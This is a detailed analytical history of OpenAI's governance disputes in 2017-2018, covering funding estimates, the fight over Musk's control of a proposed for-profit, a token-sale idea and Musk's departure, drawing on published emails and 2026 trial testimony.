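The $10 billion was ten times the $1 billion commitment that Musk had promised to underwrite, and about 75 times what donors gave. By OpenAI's count in 2024, less than $45 million came from Musk and more than $90 million from others. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) puts Musk's contribution at over $44 million, but Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI was using $38 million by the trial. Contributions other than cash may explain the gap, since OpenAI's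 lawyers treat them separately.

Sutskever gave no yearly budget, but he thought computers might be powerful enough for AGI in as little as four years. If OpenAI had spent $12 million in the first year and $10 billion over all four, its spending would have grown about ninefold each year, to roughly $110 million, $980 million and then $8.9 billion. Donors could perhaps have covered the first two years. The founders had good reason to think a nonprofit would eventually run out of money, but they did not need to replace it in 2017.

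Brockman's private notes support this. In a November 2017 entry that OpenAI published, he wrote that the laboratory needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". He and Sutskever could have argued that it was better to change early because a charity's assets become harder to move into a company as they become more valuable, but they do not do so in the published messages.

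OpenAI's later accounts make the need for money sound more immediate than the emails do. The company says in its 2024 post that the founders realised in early 2017 that they would need "billions of dollars per year". The first detailed argument in the published emails dates from June, and the July estimate was for under $10 billion in total. That was far too low for what OpenAI became. Altman testified in 2026 that the company had raised about $175 billion, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*, although much of the computing this paid for serves customers.

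Musk was sure that donors would not give enough. In the November notes, Brockman records him saying that people would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion. Musk also complained that he had provided 70% of the cash, though he had expected to be one donor among several. If he was right about the 70%, most of the $90 million from other donors must have arrived later, so he was too pessimistic about them. But they would have had to give about a hundred times as much to pay for the hardware.

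OpenAI could not be sure of attracting investors either. Karan Girotra, a professor quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, said that nonprofit money can build big things, but that uncertainty about AI made the early OpenAI a risky investment. Still, in January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people he had approached had an appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

### From the July meeting to the Dota match

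On 13 July, the day after Sutskever's long email, he and Brockman met Musk to discuss merging OpenAI with Cerebras, an AI chip start-up. Sutskever thought exclusive access to Cerebras's chips would put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition". They also discussed OpenAI's structure. That night Brockman texted Zilis that Musk had said the nonprofit was "def the right one early on, may not be the right one now". Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed "for a number of reasons".

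These are Brockman's words, although OpenAI's counterclaims quote some of them as Musk's. They are still good evidence, because Brockman wrote them within hours to someone who worked for Musk and could easily have checked them. He does not list the reasons, but one was surely the cost of hardware. Another may have been pay, since six months later he told Musk that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only on comp".

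Musk still sought donations. At the same meeting he said he was going to Sun Valley, where technology and media executives gather each year, to ask someone to donate.

Eight days later he sent Brockman and Sutskever the article about China's plans for AI and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied that he agreed completely and that the path "must be" in three stages:

1. an AI research nonprofit, through the end of 2017
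2. a for-profit doing AI research and hardware, starting in 2018
3. a government project, with the date given as "when: ??"

China was an odd reason to become a for-profit. If the Chinese government would do whatever it took to get OpenAI's work, the laboratory needed better security and perhaps more secrecy, which shareholders would not provide. That danger is a better argument for the government project. Brockman's plan also shows that he saw the for-profit as a temporary way to pay for hardware until AI became important enough for a state to take over. This resembles the Manhattan Project in Altman's first email more closely than a charity does. The nonprofit had also become a temporary stage, with about five months left.

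On 11 August OpenAI's program beat some of the world's best Dota players one-on-one. That night Musk wrote to the other three, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." He offered to host the meeting at a house he had just bought near San Francisco.

Musk did not say in the email what the next step was, but the talks that followed were about a for-profit. Brockman testified in 2026 that Musk supported the conversion especially after the Dota victory (Miller, 2026). The result was scientifically limited, because the program had mastered only the small version of the game, and Sutskever expected the full version to need experiments at least ten times larger. A month earlier, opponents could still beat it by "playing weirdly". The victory was much better as evidence for investors, because a method that improved with more computing had won in public. Later that month,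 according to Zilis's notes in The Verge's list, Brockman and Sutskever hoped to raise well over $100 million to start, since they feared that a data centre alone would cost that much.

### What each founder wanted to keep

By early September the founders were discussing what the new company should keep from the nonprofit. According to call notes that OpenAI published in 2026, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that they had to work out how to move from a nonprofit to something that was an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" and also "B-corp or C-corp or something". He said it was "absolutely vital" that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground".

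So Musk wanted to keep OpenAI's reputation as a charity. He may also have cared about deserving it, but "tell the story" suggests he was thinking about how the change would look. OpenAI had used that reputation to recruit, and recruiting would get harder if it seemed to have used a charity to start a business. Musk cared less about the legal form. He would keep the nonprofit, but he did not say what it would do.

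Sutskever preferred a new entity with a binding commitment to the mission over a C corp alongside the nonprofit. He suggested wording the mission as minimising existential risk by building friendly AGI. He had "no opinion" on whether the old nonprofit survived, so long as the main entity had "something fundamentally philanthropic" about it. This condition is more demanding than Musk's, since a company can have a good reputation without any duty to the public. Musk agreed that Sutskever's proposal sounded better. He promised to look into B-corps the next day, and afterwards texted Zilis and others that they should "get going on creating the OpenAI B Corp".

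Brockman contributes little to the notes beyond asking how much time Musk would give and saying "yep", but his other writings suggest that he had a personal interest in the change. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer questioned Brockman in court about a 2017 journal entry in which he had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 20 September, he and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. This doesn't refute the argument that OpenAI needed billions for computers, but it gave Brockman and Sutskever another reason to find that argument convincing.

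In the same email they objected to buying Cerebras through Tesla, because Tesla had a duty to maximise its shareholders' returns, which was "not aligned with OpenAI's mission". This objection resembles the launch announcement's argument that a laboratory works better without having to earn a return, but they did not apply it to the investors in their own future company.

Altman's views that summer are hard to establish. OpenAI says in its counterclaims that he agreed it was time to create a for-profit, and he had told Musk about B-corps, but its published collections include no message from these months in which he advocates a for-profit. The call notes don't record him speaking, and Musk wrote in his text to Zilis that there was "still no word from Sam Altman".

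His original reason for a nonprofit, that the technology should belong to the world, does not come up on the call or in the published messages of June and July. By September, Brockman and Sutskever were circulating a table of who would own what percentage of the new company.

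## The dispute over one-person control, August to September 2017

By late August 2017 the founders broadly agreed that OpenAI needed a company that could raise capital, but they had not settled who would control it. Musk wanted at least initial control. The other three had to decide whether they still objected to one man controlling AGI when that man was their co-chair and largest donor. Brockman and Sutskever nearly agreed to give him control before they refused.

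### Zilis's memo of 28 August

Zilis wrote to Musk just after midnight on 28 August. She had spent part of the weekend talking with Brockman and Sutskever, and she summarized the conversation as seven unanswered questions about control, time, shares and money. She said she was passing on what she had heard and "not advocating for any of this".

She wrote that the pair seemed to insist on only one point, an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would hold absolute control of AGI once it existed. Power over the company had to be distributed after the first two or three years, whatever happened to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever in the meantime.

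Zilis thought Brockman and Sutskever would accept Musk having "near full control" in those first years if he put in five to ten hours a week, and less control if he put in less time. They feared that if he spent less time, he would make decisions without knowing enough. They also wondered about an override for extreme cases in which everyone else disagreed with him.

So they did not object to one person controlling the company while it was trying to build AGI, only to one person controlling AGI once it existed. This was defensible given Sutskever's July forecast, which allowed at least four years for the computers and another two to four for the right algorithm. On that forecast, a limit of two or three years on Musk's control would have expired before AGI arrived. If AGI had arrived before the limit expired, though, Musk would still have been in charge.

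Musk replied within minutes that the memo was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage the pair to go and start a company. She explained Musk's position to Birchall that month, in an exhibit listed by The Verge: "Elon wants to have control to prevent this from going squirrely."

Brockman testified in 2026 that the others also refused Musk in person, at a meeting in late August 2017. TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Musk had recently given his co-founders Teslas, and Sutskever had commissioned a painting of one for him. When they told Musk he could not have full control, he sat in silence for several minutes and said, "I decline." Then he took the painting and asked when they would be leaving OpenAI. Brockman said he had thought Musk was going to hit him.

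The emails from the following weeks do not fit this account very well. In September Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk a majority of the shares, and Musk complimented them on the quality of the discussion. They may have refused him in August and then softened, or Brockman may be remembering a less clear-cut argument as an outright refusal.

### The halted donation and the share table

Musk also stopped his regular donations. Later in August, Birchall told Musk he had "held off" on the usual quarterly payment of $5 million and asked whether to keep holding off, and Musk said yes. By Birchall's figures, Musk had given $15.4 million in 2016 and $16 million in 2017, so the laboratory could not easily do without his money. OpenAI says Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations in the meantime.

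Musk had an innocent reason to pause his donations, since money given to a charity buys no shares and he expected to invest in a company soon. But the pause also pressured the people he was negotiating with, and he must have known that.

Musk seems to have started by asking for far more than half of the company. Altman told the court that "an early number" was 90%, CTV News reported. No published message confirms the figure, but the August memo also suggests a large majority stake. Zilis thought that Brockman and Sutskever would settle for stakes slightly above a tenth of Musk's. If each of the other three founders had held exactly a tenth as much as Musk, and the staff had held 10% of the company, Musk's share would have been about 69%.

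By 4 September Musk had lowered his demand. That evening, either Brockman or Zilis texted the other that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60". OpenAI attributes the line to Zilis, but the order of the messages suggests that Brockman wrote it.

Birchall later sent Musk a "more user friendly version" of a share table, which he said Sutskever and Brockman were proposing.

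| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| Musk | 51.20% |
| Altman | 11.01% |
| Brockman | 11.01% |
| Sutskever | 11.01% |
| Remainder, apparently for staff | 15.77% |

Brockman and Sutskever proposed the table that gave Musk 51%, although he did insist on a majority and his critics sometimes cite the figure as his demand. Local News Matters, which covered Brockman's testimony, also describes the table as their proposal. They had done well on shares since August, because 11.01% is more than a fifth of Musk's stake, about twice what Zilis had thought would satisfy them. Their one non-negotiable point, a limit of two or three years on Musk's control, does not appear in the published messages of early September.

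Musk still thought they were asking for too much. When Brockman sent him a proposed table that month, with a note on how much each founder could afford to invest, Musk replied, "Guys, you are pushing too hard here." It isn't clear whether this was the same table.

In the texts of 4 September, Zilis asked Brockman what power the shares would carry if "all the power rests with the board". The shares would determine who got the money, but they would determine who ran the company only if shareholders elected the directors in the ordinary way. Brockman wasn't sure whether or when the company would move to a "traditional board". If it did, a holder of 51.20% could normally elect most or all of the directors.

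### The board Musk proposed on 13 September

Sutskever had suggested a board with three seats for Musk and one each for himself, Brockman and Altman. This would have split the votes evenly between Musk and the other three founders, so neither side could have acted alone. On 13 September Musk replied that his investment round should carry the right to appoint four directors, "not three", which would have given him a majority.

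The other founders would keep their three seats unless they left or lost the confidence of most ordinary shareholders. Musk did not expect to fill his four seats immediately. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would "change quickly", because he wanted the board to grow to about 12 people, or 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". New investors and independent experts would fill the extra seats.

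| Size of board | Musk's appointees | Other founders | New directors | Musk's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 57% |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 44% |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 33% |
| 16 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 25% |

Musk's control could have been very brief, because he would lose his majority with the first new director and be in the minority with the second. He described 25% as his "min comfort level".

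Musk's proposed rule for adding directors could have let him keep his majority for as long as he liked. Nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. With seven directors, six would have to approve an eighth, including at least three of Musk's four. If two of his appointees refused, the board would stay at seven.

Any two directors could have blocked a new director, so Brockman and Sutskever would have had a veto too. But it would have helped them much less, because using it would have kept the board at the size at which Musk controlled it.

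Musk probably did not design the rule as a trap. He wrote that he was "super tired", and requiring near-unanimity is a natural way to keep unsuitable people off a board that might one day control AGI. He proposed the same threshold for removing directors, so he might not have been able to dismiss an appointee who turned against him, and one defection would have put him in a minority. He also counted the other founders' three votes with his own four, writing that on a board of 16 "we would have 7/16 votes". He was picturing the founders voting together against outsiders, while Brockman and Sutskever were starting to worry about a conflict between Musk and everyone else.

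A deadline would have removed most of the problem. The founders could have agreed that Musk's extra seats would lapse after three years, as Zilis had suggested in August, or that the board had to reach nine members by a fixed date. Musk offered neither on 13 September. According to CTV News, Altman testified that Musk would not "commit in writing" to anything that would end his long-term control.

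### Musk's reasons for wanting control

Musk told the court that he had needed to make sure the company "would go in the right direction" and that he was providing "the vast majority of the capital", according to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*. He had already given Altman the same reason in October 2015 for wanting to discuss governance. OpenAI says he told the others in 2017 that he had been "burned" before by not having control.

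An investor who puts up most of the money usually gets most of the votes, at least early on. The other founders could reply that OpenAI was not an ordinary company. Musk's past contributions were gifts to a charity, so they gave him no claim to shares in a business. He could base a claim to a majority only on what he was about to invest, and that amount does not appear in the published messages.

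Musk also testified repeatedly that new shareholders would reduce his stake over time, as they had at Tesla, where he began with a majority and now holds about 15%. OpenAI answered that nothing guaranteed he would ever give up his board majority (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*).

Both sides were partly right. Musk could easily have lost his majority of the shares. If the 51.20% was his stake before any later investment, issuing new shares equal to only 2.4% of the existing ones would have taken him below half, unless he bought some of them himself. A company that expected to spend up to $10 billion on hardware would have sold far more than that, and large new investors would probably have demanded board seats too. But Musk's appointees could have refused to enlarge the board. Tesla also weakens his argument, since he still runs it with 15% of the shares.

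The best evidence that he meant what he said is his remark, in the email of 13 September, that "we should probably lose" if everyone else the founders invited onto the board was truly against them. He would have had little reason to write that if he planned to keep control permanently, although it committed him to nothing.

### The email of 20 September

Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts" on the afternoon of 20 September, signed by himself and Brockman. They wrote that while considering their final commitment the day before, they had realised it was a mistake not to have raised several concerns. They had kept quiet because they were afraid of losing Musk and Altman as partners. They still wanted to work with Musk, and offered to give up shares and personal control and to make themselves "easily firable". But they would no longer accept a structure that gave Musk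 a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI. They answered that the negotiation had shown the opposite. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They concluded that he would probably keep his control when the company made real progress, even though he did not intend to at the time.

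The inference about Musk's character is reasonable, though not conclusive, since a founder can want clear authority in a new company and still be willing to share it later. But the argument works even if Musk was sincere, because people with a great deal of power tend to find good reasons for keeping it a little longer, and nobody could have held him to "this will change quickly". He might also have died or sold his stake. OpenAI says that when the founders discussed succession, Musk surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* quotes Altman's version, in which Musk said that he hadn't thought about it much but that "maybe I should pass it to my children". That sounds more like an unprepared answer than a plan, but the others were right to worry that he had no better answer.

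Musk had also told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to build AGI, it would be "much more important than any individual". A researcher who quit at that point would leave behind the computers, code and colleagues needed to finish the work.

This is persuasive about the last stage before AGI, but researchers can have a lot of power before then. In 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave and the board took him back. Sutskever had helped to remove him, but then signed the letter calling for his return. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports his testimony that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Musk's point was better than the email allowed, but it works only when most of the staff are willing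 to leave together, and in 2017 only two people were objecting.

Finally, they wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Like Musk, they were afraid that Hassabis could create one. They argued that the new company should therefore not be set up in a way that would allow Musk to make himself a dictator, especially when they could design a different structure.

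This argument holds whether or not Musk was a better man than Hassabis. If the danger lies in any one person having that much power, good character does not remove it, because nobody can be sure of a person's character in advance and character may change. The argument's weakness is that Brockman and Sutskever did not describe the alternative structure. Running a company also requires some degree of control, and they could not say how much was too much.

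They thought the nonprofit had avoided this problem because both Musk and Altman were in it and Altman had been "a genuine counterbalance", not because of its legal structure. The structure had helped more than they acknowledged. OpenAI's registration form of August 2017 listed Musk as one of three directors, while under his proposal he would have appointed four of seven. Donors to a nonprofit get no votes in return for their money, though they can stop giving, as Musk had just done.

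### Doubts about Altman and about themselves

Brockman and Sutskever did not fully trust Altman either. They praised his judgement on difficult questions but said they did not understand his "cost function", meaning what he was trying to achieve. He wanted to be chief executive too, and his stated reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his "political goals".

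The published emails contain no answer from Altman to these questions, but the questions complicate the view that he was defending the principle. The email says that he "stood his ground" on long-term control while Brockman and Sutskever were ready to sweep it "under the rug". But if Altman wanted the top job himself, he had a second reason to resist giving Musk absolute power. Musk testified that Altman at first supported his proposal and then, as Musk understood it, persuaded the other two to oppose it.

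The email criticises both Musk and Altman, which fits The Verge's reading that the exchange placed them "essentially on one side". But on the question of control, Altman was closer to the people who wrote it than to Musk.

They were hardest on themselves, writing that they had not pushed on control because they expected to make money in two or three years and "thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They compared this attitude to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they do not really believe they will build AGI. The comparison is a good one, because an 11% share looks like a fine reward, and control looks like a detail, to someone who thinks the company is an ordinary start-up. They wrote that they had avoided thinking about success because it had seemed "so hubristic".

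The admission makes the rest of the email more believable, since it embarrassed the writers and weakened their bargaining position. It doesn't show that their motives were pure by 20 September. In a journal entry written during the talks and quoted by TechCrunch, Brockman called the talks "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose. His objections were practical as well as moral, and he later testified that Musk did not know AI and was unlikely to spend the time to learn. Still, he and Sutskever could have signed if they had cared only about money.

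### The replies

Musk replied nine minutes later: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He told them to either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said that discussions were over and that he would no longer fund OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". At 3:08 he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table".

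Musk did not answer any of the arguments about control, but his complaint had some merit. He had paid most of the laboratory's costs as a charitable donor, and the two people running it had just admitted that financial return had been driving their decisions. They had also not yet signed the agreement not to poach staff. If they left and took the team with them, his donations would have paid for the early research of a company he did not own.

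But he had spent the previous weeks negotiating for more than half of that company. His threat to stop funding was also not entirely new, since he had approved the halt to his quarterly payments in August. Those payments did not resume, according to Lopatto (2026).

Altman wrote the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Of the two options Musk had left open, only the nonprofit kept everybody together. It also kept Altman and Musk as equal co-chairs. Altman may have been sincere, but he gave no reason for his enthusiasm and did not mention one-person control or respond to the doubts about him.

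### Whether the founders had feared this from the start

Altman testified in 2026 that "part of the reason we started OpenAI" was that no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". The last phrase closely resembles the argument Brockman and Sutskever made in September 2017, so Altman may have been attributing a later argument to the founding in 2015. The earlier messages are better evidence of the founders' reasons at the time.

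Altman and Musk's earlier private messages and their drafts of the launch announcement show that they feared concentrated power. Musk's note of 27 April 2016 came closest to the principle at issue in the 2017 dispute, because in it he objected to control of AI by any one person as well as by any one company.

But in all of these messages the danger came from outside the founding group, usually from Google or DeepMind. Altman's June 2015 plan for five governors would also have left the hardest decisions to a few people, and neither he nor Musk seems to have found this troubling. One early message, Sutskever's November 2015 text about Musk bankrolling the project, apparently did concern a founder's power, but Sutskever was worried about a donor's influence on a small laboratory and did not mention AGI.

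The fear of an AGI dictatorship therefore dates from the founding, but there is no surviving message from before August 2017 in which anyone raises it about the founders themselves. Altman's plan of 20 November 2015 would have prevented sole control by giving him, Musk and Sutskever one vote each, but he did not say that this was why he chose it.

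## Keeping the nonprofit after the for-profit talks failed, September 2017 to 2018

Musk ended the talks about a for-profit on 20 September 2017, and OpenAI remained a pure nonprofit until March 2019. For most of that time its leaders would still have preferred a for-profit. They kept the nonprofit at first because Musk, the staff and at least one large donor could all accept it, and because they did not yet need more money than donors might give.

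### Zilis's messages of 22 September

Zilis emailed Musk twice that day, in messages that The Verge lists as Exhibit 159. In the morning she reported that Brockman and Sutskever "would like to continue with the non-profit structure" and knew they would have to guarantee that they would not go off and do something else. Musk replied "Ok". Just before 6 p.m. she wrote that Altman was also happy to keep the nonprofit and continue supporting it, but that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and was taking ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

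In Zilis's summaries, none of the three gives a reason of principle for keeping the nonprofit, but Altman relayed a financial one. Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that mainly gave away Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. According to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, equal to five years of Musk's usual payments of $5 million a quarter. That figure came from Altman, and Karnofsky had not made a firm commitment.

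For the next year or two, the need for money, which had been an argument for a for-profit over the summer, became a reason to stay a nonprofit. Musk had stopped his regular payments, and a for-profit would have annoyed one of the few other people who could replace them. Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, but Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions.

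The staff were another reason not to reopen the question. Almost everyone at OpenAI had just heard that the for-profit was not happening and Altman was glad because he wanted them to get back to work.

### Musk's terms in October

By OpenAI's account, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted them to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time, and signing the agreement not to poach staff. If the board still had three members, the two seats would have given Musk three of five votes, so control was still in dispute after the founders returned to the nonprofit.

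Musk himself did not follow the rule about poaching. That same month he gave Ben Rapoport, a co-founder of Neuralink, permission to hire "directly from OpenAI".

Brockman and Sutskever never accepted the terms. They asked Zilis whether a B-corp with Musk was still possible, and she said it might be, but not for six to nine months. OpenAI says that a few weeks later Musk told them it was a happy accident that the company had fallen through, since it could never have raised enough money. He now wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla, where it would immediately have a billion-dollar budget. OpenAI published no message from Musk making this offer, but Brockman's notes from November show that the founders were worried about it.

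### Brockman's notes of 6 November

The notes begin with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever discussing what to say to Musk about Tesla. None of them argued in this conversation that OpenAI ought to be a nonprofit. Sutskever leaned towards a B-corp but said that his preferences were "not set in stone" and that he could "be made happy in the non-profit world". Altman, who had declared himself enthusiastic about the nonprofit less than seven weeks earlier, now said that if the other two were not going to be happy with it, "let's figure out the b-corp". He called his own views weakly held and said he cared much more about having the two of them motivated.

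Brockman and Sutskever then had breakfast, after which Brockman wrote the line that Musk's lawyers would make famous, "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp". He went on that they also wanted to get back to work, and that it was "not super clear how we get there". Elsewhere in the entry he ranked three ways forward:

1. a B-corp with an "appropriate control structure"
2. a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding"
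3. quitting to do their own thing

He left joining Tesla off the list. "We would have preferred the b-corp," he wrote, "but we prefer the non-profit to tesla." His conditions were that Musk not control the B-corp and that the nonprofit not be poor.

Brockman also thought they could not honestly tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He thought they should say that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. He guessed that they would be in a "totally diff world" once OpenAI had shown off its robot hand and won at five-a-side Dota. Waiting was sensible, since better results would attract both donors and investors.

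He was less comfortable about Musk. "The true answer is that we want him out," he wrote. He could not see OpenAI becoming a for-profit "without a very nasty fight". He wrote that Musk would correctly say they "weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting the for-profit, "just without him".

The notes end with a meeting with Musk. Brockman and Sutskever told him they "wanted to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there", according to a passage quoted in the judge's January 2026 ruling (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). Musk thought they would fail. He had tried hard to win Gates over, but Gates "didn't even stop by office", and Moskovitz had donated but never came in person. Musk told them to go ahead anyway, and offered to reduce his title if that would help them attract someone.

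Brockman thought this was the best way the meeting could have gone. He then wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from him [Musk]" by converting to a B-corp without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He thought this would wrong Musk, who had just been generous to them. He did not mention the other donors or the public, whom the charity existed to benefit.

### Concealment, or no commitment

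Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had reassured him in September while secretly planning a for-profit. Gonzalez Rogers, who at that stage had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, thought a jury might agree. She wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive".

OpenAI responds that the founders never accepted Musk's terms, so they had no commitment to break. On this reading, Brockman didn't promise to stay a nonprofit because he worried about making that promise and then changing his mind. In its motion for judgment without a trial, OpenAI (2025) called the September statements "at best, expressions of present feeling". Brockman also told the jury that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*).

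OpenAI has the better argument about the promise. On 22 September Brockman and Sutskever said what they would like to do. The only guarantee Zilis mentions was that they would stay, which Musk had demanded two days before. In November Brockman decided not to claim to be committed because the claim might prove false. He would have had little reason to write that down if he intended to deceive Musk about this.

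But the notes do show that Brockman and Sutskever kept something from Musk. He knew they had wanted a for-profit, from weeks of negotiating one with them. He may not have known that it was still their first choice, or that they wanted him gone. OpenAI says their preference "was not a secret" and that they shared it with Musk and his staff. That is hard to reconcile with Brockman's view that Musk could "correctly" accuse them of dishonesty. On 1 January 2018 Sutskever wrote to Musk, calling him the "most overwhelmingly competent person in the world", and Brockman told him it was an honour to work alongside him. They may have meant it, but Musk could not have guessed from these messages that they had wanted him gone.

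What they told Musk in November was true, since they did try to raise donations, but they left out what they hoped would come afterwards. They were concealing a wish more than a plan, because they had no plan yet. Days later, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote only that "maybe we should flip to a for profit". In the same entry he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions", which makes his scruples of 6 November look less firm.

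*OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* reports that Brockman said in court that "morally bankrupt" referred to voting Musk off the board. This explanation is only partly convincing. The founders did consider removing Musk that month, and Sutskever felt that they morally should not. But in the sentence itself, Brockman says the wrong would be "to convert to a b-corp without him", which they would probably have done by removing Musk.

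### The digital currency

In January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering (ICO), in which an organisation sells digital tokens to the public, as a way to raise money without selling shares in OpenAI. They hoped to raise $10 billion, the upper limit of Sutskever's estimate of the hardware's cost. Zilis later described the idea as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", so buyers would apparently have paid early for computing time.

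Selling tokens of this kind appeals to a nonprofit because buyers do not get a vote for the board or a claim on the profits. OpenAI says the sale would have involved a for-profit subsidiary, but the charity would not have needed to give outside investors power over it.

By OpenAI's account, Musk supported the ICO in mid-January and told the others that they had solved the long-term funding problem. On 21 January Altman warned him that some of OpenAI's safety researchers had "a lot of concerns" about it. Altman wanted to consult the whole team, and Musk answered, "Absolutely." Ten days later Musk wrote that he would not support the idea, because it would cause "a massive loss of credibility for OpenAI" and everyone else involved. Brockman replied that he and the others had been coming to the same view.

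They were probably right to drop the token sale. Many token sales at the time were frauds. When lawyers asked Musk about the plan in 2026, he said of cryptocurrencies that "most of them are scams" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also had more to lose than most sellers because it was a charity that depended on its reputation.

### The "moral high ground"

In his 31 January email rejecting the ICO, Musk also wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He thought the only ways out were a big expansion of OpenAI, a big expansion of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps both. He said expanding OpenAI would require much larger donations and "highly credible people" on the board. If things did not improve, he would cut his involvement to almost nothing and say so publicly.

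Brockman answered just before eleven that night, in an email that OpenAI published in 2024. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he wrote, and the first step he listed for keeping it was "Try our best to remain a non-profit." He wrote that AI was going to "shake up the fabric of society," and that OpenAI's "fiduciary duty should be to humanity." He also wanted more work on safety, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." And he wanted OpenAI to give governments policy advice they could trust.

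A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. The directors of an ordinary company owe theirs to the company and its shareholders, while the directors of a charity owe theirs to its purpose. Brockman was therefore making a real argument for the legal form, which few of the earlier messages do. The argument is that if AI is going to change everyone's life, the people who control it should not have to put investors first.

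There are good reasons to doubt that this was pure conviction. Brockman called the moral high ground a "tool". He was writing to Musk, a donor who had threatened that afternoon to walk away, and he used a phrase that Musk had used on the September call about a B-corp. "Try our best" also left him a way out. In the same email he reported that potential backers were more interested in investing than donating, and that Altman was working on another "fundraising structure". He wanted a staff of 900 by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017, and is unlikely to have expected donations to pay for that. Less than three months earlier, he had put a B-corp at the top of his list.

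The email suggests that Brockman probably believed the board's duty should be to humanity, and valued the rest of the nonprofit for what it did for OpenAI's reputation. At the trial he said that OpenAI's nonprofit mission had given it "moral high ground" over competitors like DeepMind, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

### Karpathy's case for Tesla

Karpathy emailed Musk an hour after Brockman did. He warned that open research was helping Google, and he compared what the laboratories could spend. DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 had been about $250 million, excluding computing, and he thought they might have doubled since. Google's parent company, which had made a profit of about $20 billion that year, could easily afford this. OpenAI was "burning cash" and had no such parent.

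He considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit and thought the current team would attract plenty of investment. But building a product would "steal focus from AI research", and investors might push "in the wrong directions". He preferred that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Tesla already had the cars, the onboard computers and the factories, which he compared to the first stage of a rocket. OpenAI's researchers would help build the second stage, a self-driving car. In two or three years, Tesla could be selling enough of them to pay for AI research on Google's scale.

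In her January 2026 order, Gonzalez Rogers attributes the "cash cow" proposal to Musk, but the words come from an email by Karpathy. Musk adopted the idea at once. He forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever and wrote that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google".

Karpathy's worry about investors also counts against his own plan to merge OpenAI with Tesla, because Tesla was a public company with a duty to its shareholders. Brockman and Sutskever had objected in September to buying Cerebras through Tesla for that reason. The merger would also have put OpenAI under Musk, four months after the two men had refused to give him control of a new company. Karpathy worked for Tesla, so he was not a neutral adviser.

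His argument about money was stronger, because in early 2018 it was hard to see where else OpenAI would get billions of dollars a year. He could think of nothing else that might bring in that much capital "within a decade". But self-driving took far longer than he expected, and OpenAI raised the money without Tesla.

### Musk's departure

Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff at a meeting on 20 February 2018. OpenAI says he encouraged them to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year. He would work on advanced AI at Tesla, because he did not believe any other organisation he could use would get that much money. He told Zilis that he would try to move "three or four people" from OpenAI to Tesla.

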